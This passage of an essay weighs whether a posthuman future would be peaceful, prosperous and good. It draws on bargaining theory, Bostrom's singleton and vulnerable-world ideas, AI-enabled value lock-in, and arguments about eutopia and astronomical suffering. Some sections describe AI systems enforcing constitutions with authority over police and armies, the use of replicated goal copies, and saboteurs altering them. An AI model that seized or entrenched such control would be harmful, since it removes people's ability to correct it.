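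If humans did not attack, they might get peace on very poor terms. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, humans have a 1% chance of winning a war, and the posthumans would lose only 1 by fighting. The posthumans would expect 98 from war, so humans could bargain for 2 at most. In a rich enough world, 2% might still be plenty. But if posthumans cared about humans so much that killing them would feel like a further loss of 30, they would expect only 68 from war, and humans could keep up to 32. The less power humans have, the more their fate depends on what posthumans value. Ćirković's question about motives therefore matters most when the two sides have unequal power. The beings he describes might have lost sympathy along with aggression, since sympathy also evolved.

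### Why better technology need not favour peace

Amodei drew a similar distinction in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty largely because of the kind of technology it is. He saw no strong reason to expect the same for peace or democracy, since human conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides. Cancer researchers don't face an opponent who can also use AI, whereas a country that builds a better missile prompts its enemy to build a better defence, and both may end up poorer and no safer.

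Amodei was writing about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, when the people in conflict would still be human. His reasoning also applies to posthumans as long as they have rivals. Enhancement that made every side ten times as capable would leave their relative strength unchanged, but the balance of power could shift sharply if one side were enhanced before the others.

He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure peace by using AI to gain a decisive military advantage and then sharing the benefits with countries that joined it. If the coalition won that advantage quickly and without a fight, peace might follow. But in Fearon's model, a rival that saw the coalition pulling ahead would be the declining side, with a reason to attack before it was too late. The promise to share benefits could remove that reason only if the rival believed the coalition would keep it.

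In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei was more worried about war. He still wanted democracies to have powerful AI for their defence, but he was no longer sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country with a large lead in AI. Such a country might find ways to locate and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. Any of these would make it more advantageous to strike first, and a rival that only suspected such an ability might feel pressure to use its own weapons while they still worked.

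## Judging whether a good condition would last

Even if posthumans settled their disputes, shared their wealth and lost any reason to attack one another, their peace and prosperity would still have to last for the claim to be true. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because over unlimited time peace has a real chance of surviving only if the yearly risk of losing it keeps falling.

### How fast the risk must fall

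Take a peaceful order with a 10% chance of breaking down in its first century. If the risk stays at 10%, the order has about a 35% chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.9¹⁰) and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. If the risk halves every century instead, the chance that the order lasts for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

Nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and an order that gets through them will probably never end.

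A good condition can be certain to end even if the risk of its ending falls every century. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century, 5% (a half of 10%) in the second, about 3.3% (a third of 10%) in the third, and so on. The condition may last a very long time, but it will eventually end, because the sum of these risks grows without limit. It has a chance of lasting for ever only if the risks of all the centuries add up to a finite total. They would add up to 20%, for example, if the risk started at 10% and halved every century.

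| Risk of breakdown per century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | 35% | under 0.01% | practically nil | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 74% | 59% | 37% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A small risk that nobody can remove would make even the best case unlikely to last. If the order in the bottom row also faced a steady 0.01% risk per century, its chance of lasting a million years would drop to about 30%, and it would have no chance of lasting for ever.

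A thousand years of peace is a much easier target. The chance of achieving it would be about 90% if the risk of war stayed at about 1% per century, or if it started at about 5% and halved every century. Ten halvings would cut the risk about a thousandfold, and statisticians disagree about whether the record of war since 1823 shows even one.

An order's survival is some evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an order cannot fail, and an 80% chance that it faces a 10% risk of failing every century. If it lasts 1,000 years, the chance that it cannot fail rises to about 42%. But at the outset, its chance of lasting forever is only 20%. An optimist about the very long run needs to explain what could make an order permanent.

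### Competition, and a world without rivals

Competition could keep the risk high even among posthumans who never fought. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition could gradually destroy a good society. In the first, minds running on computers outsource their arithmetic to specialised software, then the work of putting their thoughts into words, then their personal decisions. Minds that insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The resulting economy might be immensely productive but contain nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the second, minds remain conscious, but those that do only dull, repetitive work outcompete those that spend time on love, humour, art and play.

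Bostrom notes that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, because evolution has not yet adapted humans to contraception and wealth. He reasons that among minds that could copy themselves, such adaptation could take days instead of generations, and whatever traits led to the most copies would spread, whether or not anyone valued them.

Bostrom doubts that art and humour would survive as displays, like a peacock's tail, which shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it. Many such displays evolved to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. These minds could also hire an auditor to certify their qualities instead of displaying them. Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will lead somewhere desirable, though he does not claim that either scenario will happen.

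Preventing such minds from appearing would be difficult. Careful checking could eliminate random copying errors, but minds would still change as they learned and enhanced themselves, and some people alive today would happily copy themselves without limit. Bostrom prefers to change which kinds of minds succeed, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising the kinds worth having. A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually either give up the policy or be overwhelmed by them. He therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

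In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own rule and control such things as taxes and territory. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone adopts because its followers favour one another. A government of the whole Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could stop arms races and enforce the long-term bargains that rivals in Fearon's model cannot trust each other to keep.

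Bostrom also suggests how a singleton could steadily reduce its own risk of breaking up. It could give every group of colonists a basic desire to obey its laws, including one requiring stricter checks on their descendants as technology improved. The probability of defection would then approach zero. By the arithmetic above, it would have to do so quickly, and the number of colonies matters too. If that number doubled every century, the risk per colony would have to halve each century to keep the total risk constant, and fall by three-quarters to halve the total.

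The argument about competition is theoretical. Natural selection is well established, but we can only guess which minds would win. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. His historical evidence is that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. The recent trend is less clear. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. No singleton has ever existed, and the only support for the idea that one could suppress every challenge for ever is that no known law of nature rules it out.

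### What could make an order permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was really uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore still change within limits. They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. This argument leaves open whether people would choose to do so.

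Human institutions drift partly because officials die and their successors read the rules differently. A machine official could avoid this by keeping several copies of its goals. Suppose it has three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage before the next inspection, when it restores all of them to the majority version. This fails only if at least two copies are damaged, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies the chance is about 0.001%, and each further pair cuts it by a factor of roughly thirty. A society that added a pair of copies every century could make the risk of accidental damage fall fast enough for the society to last.

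Computers correct errors this way every day, so there is empirical evidence that the mechanism works for data. Values are harder to protect. If the designers gave the machine the wrong goals, every copy would contain the same mistake and the majority vote would preserve it. A saboteur who controlled the inspections could change all the copies at once. The calculation works only when failures are independent, and the most dangerous failures may not be.

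The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants its constitution to last, so it trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, gives the AI authority over the police and army, and stores copies of it in many places. As the AI learns and changes, the original version can be reloaded to check that its successors still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

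Rival powers could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military machines would obey it. This would solve the commitment problem between a declining power and a rising one. But verification would require people to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill considers possible in principle. Automated enforcement is physically possible, but no one has yet shown that this verification works against a rival trying to cheat.

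Longer lives would remove another cause of change, the death of leaders. If Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, MacAskill suggests, he could have ruled indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The founders of a good order could stay in office too. The Soviet regime changed after Stalin died in 1953, so a leader's death can clearly make a difference. But this doesn't show that a ruler who didn't age would keep the same values for thousands of years, and people often change their minds within a normal lifetime.

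MacAskill expects technology to let people prevent such changes if they want to. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence, and communities might press their members to do the same with political beliefs. Parents or rulers could also choose the values of the next generation. States and churches have long tried to shape the young, with very mixed results, so the prediction of precise control over values also rests on what might be possible.

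New inventions have often destabilised governments, and MacAskill argues that they would stop doing so at "technological maturity", when nothing important is left to discover. The argument is theoretical and has an obvious gap, since nobody knows how long reaching that point would take or whether a society would recognise it.

Early claims to space could also lock in the distribution of power. If defenders of a star system nearly always beat attackers, whoever settled it first could keep it for as long as they wished. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. His *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system, gain perhaps a billion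 times the energy that Earth receives from the sun, and outgrow everyone else without violence.

The energy estimate is calculated from known physics, but the permanent advantage of defenders is a theoretical assumption. MacAskill himself notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. If the assumption is right, it supports the case for lasting peace more than the case for shared wealth. If people stopped fighting over stars because nobody could capture them, whatever inequality existed when the stars were claimed would also last.

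These tools need not all exist at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses the 20 to secure 40. Each success gives the government more time, so the yearly risk falls, but his example leaves open how likely it is to get through each stage. If the chance is 95% every time, the government has about a 70% chance of surviving the first seven stages, which take 1,270 years, and a 42% chance of surviving the first 17, which take 1.3 million. The chance still shrinks towards zero, as in the middle row of the table. To last for ever, the government would have to make each stage safer than the last, as well as longer.

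MacAskill's historical cases are strong evidence that people would try to entrench themselves, but poor evidence that rulers succeed. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. Other attempts did not last. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I reversed her policy and outlawed the Mass. The Khmer Rouge, another of his examples, lost power in Cambodia after less than four years.

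Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of societies stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That report makes the case in much more detail, but it also lacks the most important evidence, an example of a society that actually became permanent.

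### The same tools in a tyrant's hands

The main objection to treating lock-in as a reason for optimism is that whatever made a good order permanent could also make a bad one permanent. For example, a machine that can enforce a bill of rights can also enforce a dictator's decrees.

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about this danger before most of the work on AI. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", published on Econlib (2005), he observes that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

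Caplan argues that a totalitarian state survives only if each new leader believes in the system. But to keep up with freer countries, it has to let future leaders learn about the outside world, which may destroy their faith. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession and any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries for leaders to compare with their own.

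A posthuman singleton could combine both dangers. An ageless ruler would need no successor. Bostrom points out that a bad state today may lose a war, fall behind competitors, lose people to emigration, or learn from better-run neighbours, and that none of this can happen to a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* likewise warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". MacAskill thinks a future dictator could have people designed to support him, and so might not even need to spy on them.

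Caplan put a 5% probability on a world totalitarian government arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years, according to Econlib (2008). He admits that this involves guesswork. No such government has ever existed, so the figure is an informed opinion. Its threshold of a thousand years is also far short of permanent tyranny.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that to become permanent, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change, which it calls "a tall order". History supports this. But a good singleton would also have to gain control and defeat every later challenge, so the harder permanence is to achieve, the less likely both endless tyranny and endless peace become.

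A good order might last longer than a tyranny because fewer people would want to overthrow it. That advantage would disappear if tyrants could design their subjects to be loyal, and other differences favour tyrants. MacAskill expects people who become dictators to be unusually prone to sadism, narcissism and psychopathy, and such people would be eager to keep power. Rulers who respected their descendants might hesitate to bind them for ever.

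In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) would rather aim for "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without deciding in advance what that future is. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions. Bostrom similarly suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies within itself, so that one region's mistakes did not become everyone's. Both ideas reduce the danger of locking in an error. But they also leave people free to make choices that end the peace, so viatopia's very low risk of catastrophe still needs an explanation.

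Stronger tools of control may not improve the odds much, because they can make permanent tyranny more likely as well as a permanent good order. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose that in each century a good order has a 2% chance of becoming permanent, a 1% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny and a 7% chance of breaking down in some other way. The total chance of one of these outcomes is 10% per century, so the order has a 20% chance of eventually becoming permanent and a 10% chance of turning directly into a permanent tyranny. Now suppose its leaders build a much stronger world authority, which changes the three figures to 4%, 4% and 2%. The chance of a permanent good order doubles to 40%, but the chance of turning directly into a permanent tyranny quadruples to 40%.

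A tyranny without rivals might also be peaceful. If it prevented great-power war and raised output per person, it would satisfy the weak version of the claim. It would fail the strong version unless the worst off lived well and the ruler did little violence to them.

Hanson doubts that anything would last for ever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Astronomers have seen no such civilisations, so his estimate comes from a theoretical model of when they appear. This limit matters to anyone who takes "for ever" literally, but nearly everyone else would be satisfied with a billion years of peace.

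### Will the dangerous period pass?

Some writers think the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) is high now but will later fall sharply. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils, in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. If he was right, posthumans might live after this period, when the risk would be much lower.

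In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six over the next hundred years. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries without one. Yet Ord also gave about even odds that humanity would avoid every such catastrophe and eventually fulfil its potential. Both estimates can be right only if humanity has at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever once it gets through this century. Ord explains that he is optimistic that people will learn to take these risks seriously. All his figures are judgements, and this optimism is the least well supported part.

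The philosopher David Thorstad showed in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) how much the value of preventing extinction now depends on the risk falling later. If every century is equally valuable and carries the same extinction risk r, the expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is (1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and removing all the risk from this century raises that to five. With a risk of 1%, doing the same raises it from 99 to 100. Either way, the gain is one century. People who think that the risk is high and that preventing extinction now would secure a vast future must therefore also expect the risk to drop very low soon, and Thorstad finds the arguments for such a drop weak.

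Leopold Aschenbrenner makes one of those arguments in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), an economic model in which consumption creates danger and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they devote a growing share of the economy to safety. In the model, risk rises at first and then falls fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving forever. This fails if consumption creates danger much more powerfully than safety spending reduces it. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to total consumption, whereas the largest risks on Ord's list, from AI and engineered diseases, come from particular technologies. The support for the argument is theoretical. Rich countries do spend more on preventing some harms, such as air pollution, but that is only indirect evidence about extinction.

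Space settlement is another common reason to expect risk to fall. If ten planets each had an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, all ten would be destroyed in the same century only once in ten billion centuries on average. Thorstad replies that settlement will not come soon enough to end the present danger and would not protect against every threat, since a hostile AI could travel too. Settlement would also protect peace everywhere much less well than it protects the survival of the species. Even with independent risks, if each of the ten planets had a 10% chance of a major war in a century, the chance of at least one such war would be 65%.

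Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis can answer Thorstad without proving that the risk will fall. If there is even a 10% chance that it will become negligible, the expected value of the future remains enormous, and reducing the danger today remains very valuable. This is a good reply to an argument about how to spend money, but it gives little support to a prediction of lasting peace, because it leaves a 90% chance that the danger won't pass. Others expect a friendly superintelligence to end the period by preventing every later catastrophe. Such a system would be a singleton or close to one, and would need the same untested methods of control.

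*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a reason to think the danger might never pass by itself. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need materials that are hard to produce, but physicists did not know this in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

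According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and at least a few people would use a terrible weapon if they had one. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, but peace or prosperity would have ended.

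If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the time of perils lasts until dangerous inventions run out or governments become able to control them. Cleverer beings might produce such inventions faster. If each century's inventions brought a 5% chance of devastation, the chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years would be about 60%. Posthuman wealth and good intentions between governments would not necessarily improve those odds. The hypothesis rests on a thought experiment and a few historical near misses, and Bostrom does not claim to know that it is true.

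Bostrom argues that comprehensive surveillance and effective global governance would protect against a wide range of such technologies. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter there replied that Bostrom discusses the drawbacks at length and says only that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the case for these measures. Caplan had already warned that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophes could bring about the greater threat of totalitarianism.

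Changing people's motives might make some of this surveillance unnecessary, but the change would have to be extremely reliable. If 8 billion people could all use a black-ball technology, keeping the yearly risk down to 0.01% would require the average person to have less than a one in 80 trillion chance of using it in any year. In a posthuman population of a trillion, that chance would have to be below one in 10 quadrillion.

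## Asking whether a peaceful and rich future would be a good one

Evidence that a posthuman future would be peaceful and rich is not yet evidence that it would be a utopia. Even if posthumans kept the peace for thousands of years and shared their wealth, their world could go badly by other standards. A Roman under Augustus who predicted two centuries of peace and plenty would have been largely right about the heart of the empire, but might have considered the slaves too unimportant to mention.

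### How good is good enough?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that a future could be free, peaceful and extremely rich and still lose most of the value it might have had. They compare futures with the "best feasible" one, which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Extinction has a value of zero, a "mostly-great" future has at least 50% of the best feasible future's value, and a eutopia has at least 90%.

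These percentages compare getting a future for certain with taking a gamble. For example, a future has 50% of the best feasible value if getting that future for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. People settle disputes by bargaining instead of war, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. If it lasted, this world would satisfy even the strong version of the claim about peace and prosperity. In a summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), they compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Their intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but they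 conclude that these intuitions are mistaken. A reader could just as reasonably doubt the argument because its conclusion is so strange. Anyone who prefers guaranteed common-sense utopia even to a 90% chance of the best future already regards that utopia as a eutopia.

### Mistakes that wealth would not correct

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute these practices to moral beliefs rather than scarcity, and note that often even the victims did not see that the practices were wrong. They think people could be missing similar wrongs today. Farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, and religious believers of most kinds think that most people follow the wrong faith. These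 moral and religious views cannot all be right, but if any of them is, even rich and peaceful countries are doing something terribly wrong.

One of the harder questions a posthuman society would face is how many people there should be. If value is the sum of everyone's well-being, a small population of very happy people would miss out on almost all the value that a larger one could have achieved. But some philosophers think that a life adds value only if its well-being is above a certain level, and on their view a huge population of mildly happy people could be worse than no people at all.

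Digital minds raise another problem. If people owned them like ordinary software, the minds might lead much worse lives than they could have had. If the minds instead got full voting rights, they could soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a great loss if human values have some special importance.

People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. They could fill the galaxy with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. This might be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, and a civilisation of artists and explorers would then be a huge waste of resources. But if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, it would be wasteful to spend those resources on happiness machines.

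A test of shared prosperity would detect the mistreatment of digital minds if it counted them among the worst off, but it might miss the other mistakes. A world of happiness machines, for example, would have no wars and no unmet needs, so it would satisfy most definitions of peace and prosperity. These examples show that a rich society could make such mistakes, but not how likely it would be to make them.

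### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that different kinds of value may multiply instead of adding up. They compare this to a person who has money, close relationships and otherwise good health, but lives with chronic pain. The pain alone may bring the person's well-being closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives.

In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each of which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average value is

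½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32

or about 3% of the maximum. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of only about 7%, even though its average score is 0.74. The chance of reaching at least half the maximum is

1 − ½(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24) ≈ 0.00075

where L is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. That is roughly one chance in 1,300.

Half the maximum is a slightly stricter standard than "mostly great", which requires only half the value of the best feasible future. In this model, the best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile, and its value is about 0.64, compared with a maximum of 1. The chance of reaching half of 0.64 is still only about 0.6%.

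These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| How the five factors work | Average value | Chance of at least half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 3% | 0.08% |
| Multiplied, but all five are always equal | 17% | 13% |
| Independent, and the worst factor sets the value | 17% | 3% |
| Independent and averaged | 50% | 50% |
| Independent and multiplied, but none is below 0.8 | 59% | 86% |

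It is doubtful that the factors are independent, because the same institutions would influence many of them. A society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably reason carefully about population too. Moorhouse accepts that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving the average of any single factor. Multiplying the factors is also a choice. It is plausible for happiness and freedom if a life without either is worth very little, but less plausible for beauty and scientific knowledge, since a world with little science could still be beautiful.

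The number of factors also makes a large difference. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, objected that if value depended on very many factors, people who fixed a few of them would still end up with an extreme failure. MacAskill agreed that this would hold for a hundred factors but thought it might not for five. Nobody has measured how many factors there are or how they combine. The model explains how a future could go right in most respects and still lose nearly all its value, but it cannot show that this is likely.

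### Why most moral views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument does not depend on the product model. On some moral views, twice as many good lives are always twice as good. Humanity might eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a Milky Way full of happy people would have only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, people would also have to find the very best use of the resources, which Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to be far better than an ordinary good use. They call views like this "fussy".

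On other views, value has an upper limit, so a modest utopia might come close to the best possible outcome. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is probably too small for the limit to matter.

If the ceiling on value applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how good and bad are combined. Suppose that, under some view, they count separately, with a limit on each, and a common-sense utopia around one star reaches half the upper limit. One star system full of equally intense misery would then reach half the lower limit. That misery would cancel half the value of a civilisation that filled every other star system within reach with happiness, so misusing about one part in 10²² of all resources would be enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

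A nearly perfect future is much easier to reach on a view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, on this view, a universe with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery is worth nothing, but adding a single common-sense utopia could make it nearly perfect.

They show convincingly that it is hard to write a formula that common-sense utopia satisfies. But their argument applies only to moral views that rank every possible gamble consistently. Many people have no such ranking, and some think certain futures cannot be compared at all.

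### Would people find the target?

Even if very few possible futures are among the best, reaching one may be easy if people try to. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers have built many aircraft because they set out to. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would aim for the best futures.

The most direct route to a good future would be for most people with power to discover what is truly good and then pursue it. It is a hopeful sign that people with very different beliefs already agree about the value of health and wealth, and that many societies have abolished slavery and given women equal rights. Advanced AI could also help people reason about ethics, and very rich people might run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on others.

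Forethought considers each of these signs weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people may agree on them now but disagree about how to use them once they have plenty. People brought up with modern values will naturally think history has been moving in the right direction. Extreme wealth also hasn't made people very generous so far. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

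If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not care. If no such truths exist, people who start with different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was the happiest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have more hope for trade between people with different values. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and cares little about anywhere else, while a much smaller group wants as many happy beings as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want. Groups that want the same resources may be able to share them too. If two groups split a galaxy equally, each gets 50% of the value it could have had for them.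 If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they might instead create beings with plenty of both and each get, say, 80%.

Such trade leads to a mostly-great future only under certain conditions:

- Some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, must reach the right moral view and want to use most of their resources to act on it.
- Their aims must be compatible with other people's. Two groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose have little to offer each other.
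- Power must be spread widely enough for people with the right view to have some.
- Nobody may lock in a bad outcome before the bargaining happens, and a majority must not ban what a minority values most.
- People must not carry out destructive threats.

The last condition could fail even in a world without war. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her. If she carries out the threat, she creates what Bob most wants to prevent. On moral views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones, even a small share of resources spent carrying out such threats could cancel most of the future's value.

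Shared wealth would help spread power, and a peaceful order might be better at preventing threats. Evidence for peace and prosperity is therefore some indirect evidence for a good future, but only if the other conditions hold.

MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. He reached that figure by judgement rather than calculation, and it could be an average of very different possibilities, such as a small chance of a nearly perfect future and a large chance of one worth very little.

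In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse points out that a future with only one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be wildly better than the present world. An optimist can therefore accept everything in *No Easy Eutopia* and still promise that posthumans will live well, but not that their world will be close to the best possible one.

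### Futures worse than nothing

Every factor in the product model lies between 0 and 1, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. A reader of the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* complained that the essays assume the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse agreed that the essays do not discuss negative futures. He said that he and MacAskill wanted to keep the argument focused and did not consider such futures very unlikely.

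The omission matters because if one of the five factors could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the average value would drop from 3% to zero, and half of all futures would be worse than extinction. Allowing two factors to be negative would make the model absurd, because two negative factors would multiply into a positive value. A better model would subtract the harm, so a future with good features worth 3% of the maximum value and suffering bad enough to count for 5% would be worth −2%.

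Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argued that humans or posthumans who settled space would probably multiply suffering. In a version last updated in 2019, he put the probability at about 70%, counting only suffering. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die young and painfully, as they do on Earth. They might run detailed simulations of evolution or war that contained conscious minds. Useful software might suffer without its owners noticing or caring.

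Settlers could also reduce suffering. Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets, but nobody knows whether such animals exist. Tomasik expects settlers to add more suffering than they prevent. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds. If it had a million times as many minds as there are now and the average mind suffered a thousandth as much, total suffering would still rise a thousandfold.

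Tomasik considers whether aliens would settle space and cause more suffering if humans stayed on Earth. For illustration, he supposes that compassionate human settlers would cause half as much suffering as aliens, but that there is a 50% chance they would lose control to less compassionate forces, which would cause as much suffering as aliens. On average, settlement from Earth would then cause 75% as much suffering as alien settlement. It would reduce suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the same region was above 75%, and he doubts that it is.

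He does not recommend trying to stop space settlement. He would rather see people who worry about suffering make a deal in which those who want to settle space agree to take stronger precautions.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give a more hopeful answer, and they count happiness as well as suffering. They first imagine today's mix of humans and animals spreading through space. This future is good on balance if creatures count in proportion to their number of neurons, but bad if they count in proportion to the square root of that number. A small animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth as much under the first rule but a thousandth as much under the second, so under the second the suffering of small wild animals outweighs human happiness.

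Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on what future beings would want. These beings might share the values that present people would hold after careful reflection, or want something unrelated, or want the exact opposite. There are so many possible goals that exact opposition seems by far the least likely. People who shape the future on purpose will therefore probably create more of what we value than of what we abhor.

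Indifference is a bigger danger than cruelty. Factory farms exist because people want cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer, and future beings might treat conscious software with the same indifference. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even a little concern could lead to enough happiness to outweigh this harm, because with the same resources, minds designed to be happy would produce much more happiness than minds designed for work would produce suffering. They conclude that a future in which posthumans settle space has positive expected value on most, but not an overwhelming majority, of the moral views that judge outcomes by welfare.

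The argument that deliberate cruelty would be rare is a good one. The comparison between happy minds and working minds is much more speculative, since nobody knows how to build either. Threats are another weakness, because a blackmailer has a reason to create exactly what the victim hates, even if nobody wants it for its own sake.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider whether later generations could stop settling space if it turned out to be harmful. They give this possibility little weight, because the people most likely to cause great suffering are the least likely to stop. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues respond in *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* that preventing human extinction could still do more harm than good in expectation.

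### Disagreements that evidence cannot settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers might learn whether software can suffer, and experience will show whether richer societies treat animals better. The Sentience Institute, a research group, lists historical progress as an argument that human expansion would be good and historical harms as an argument that it would be bad. Better evidence could help decide which is the more reliable guide to the future.

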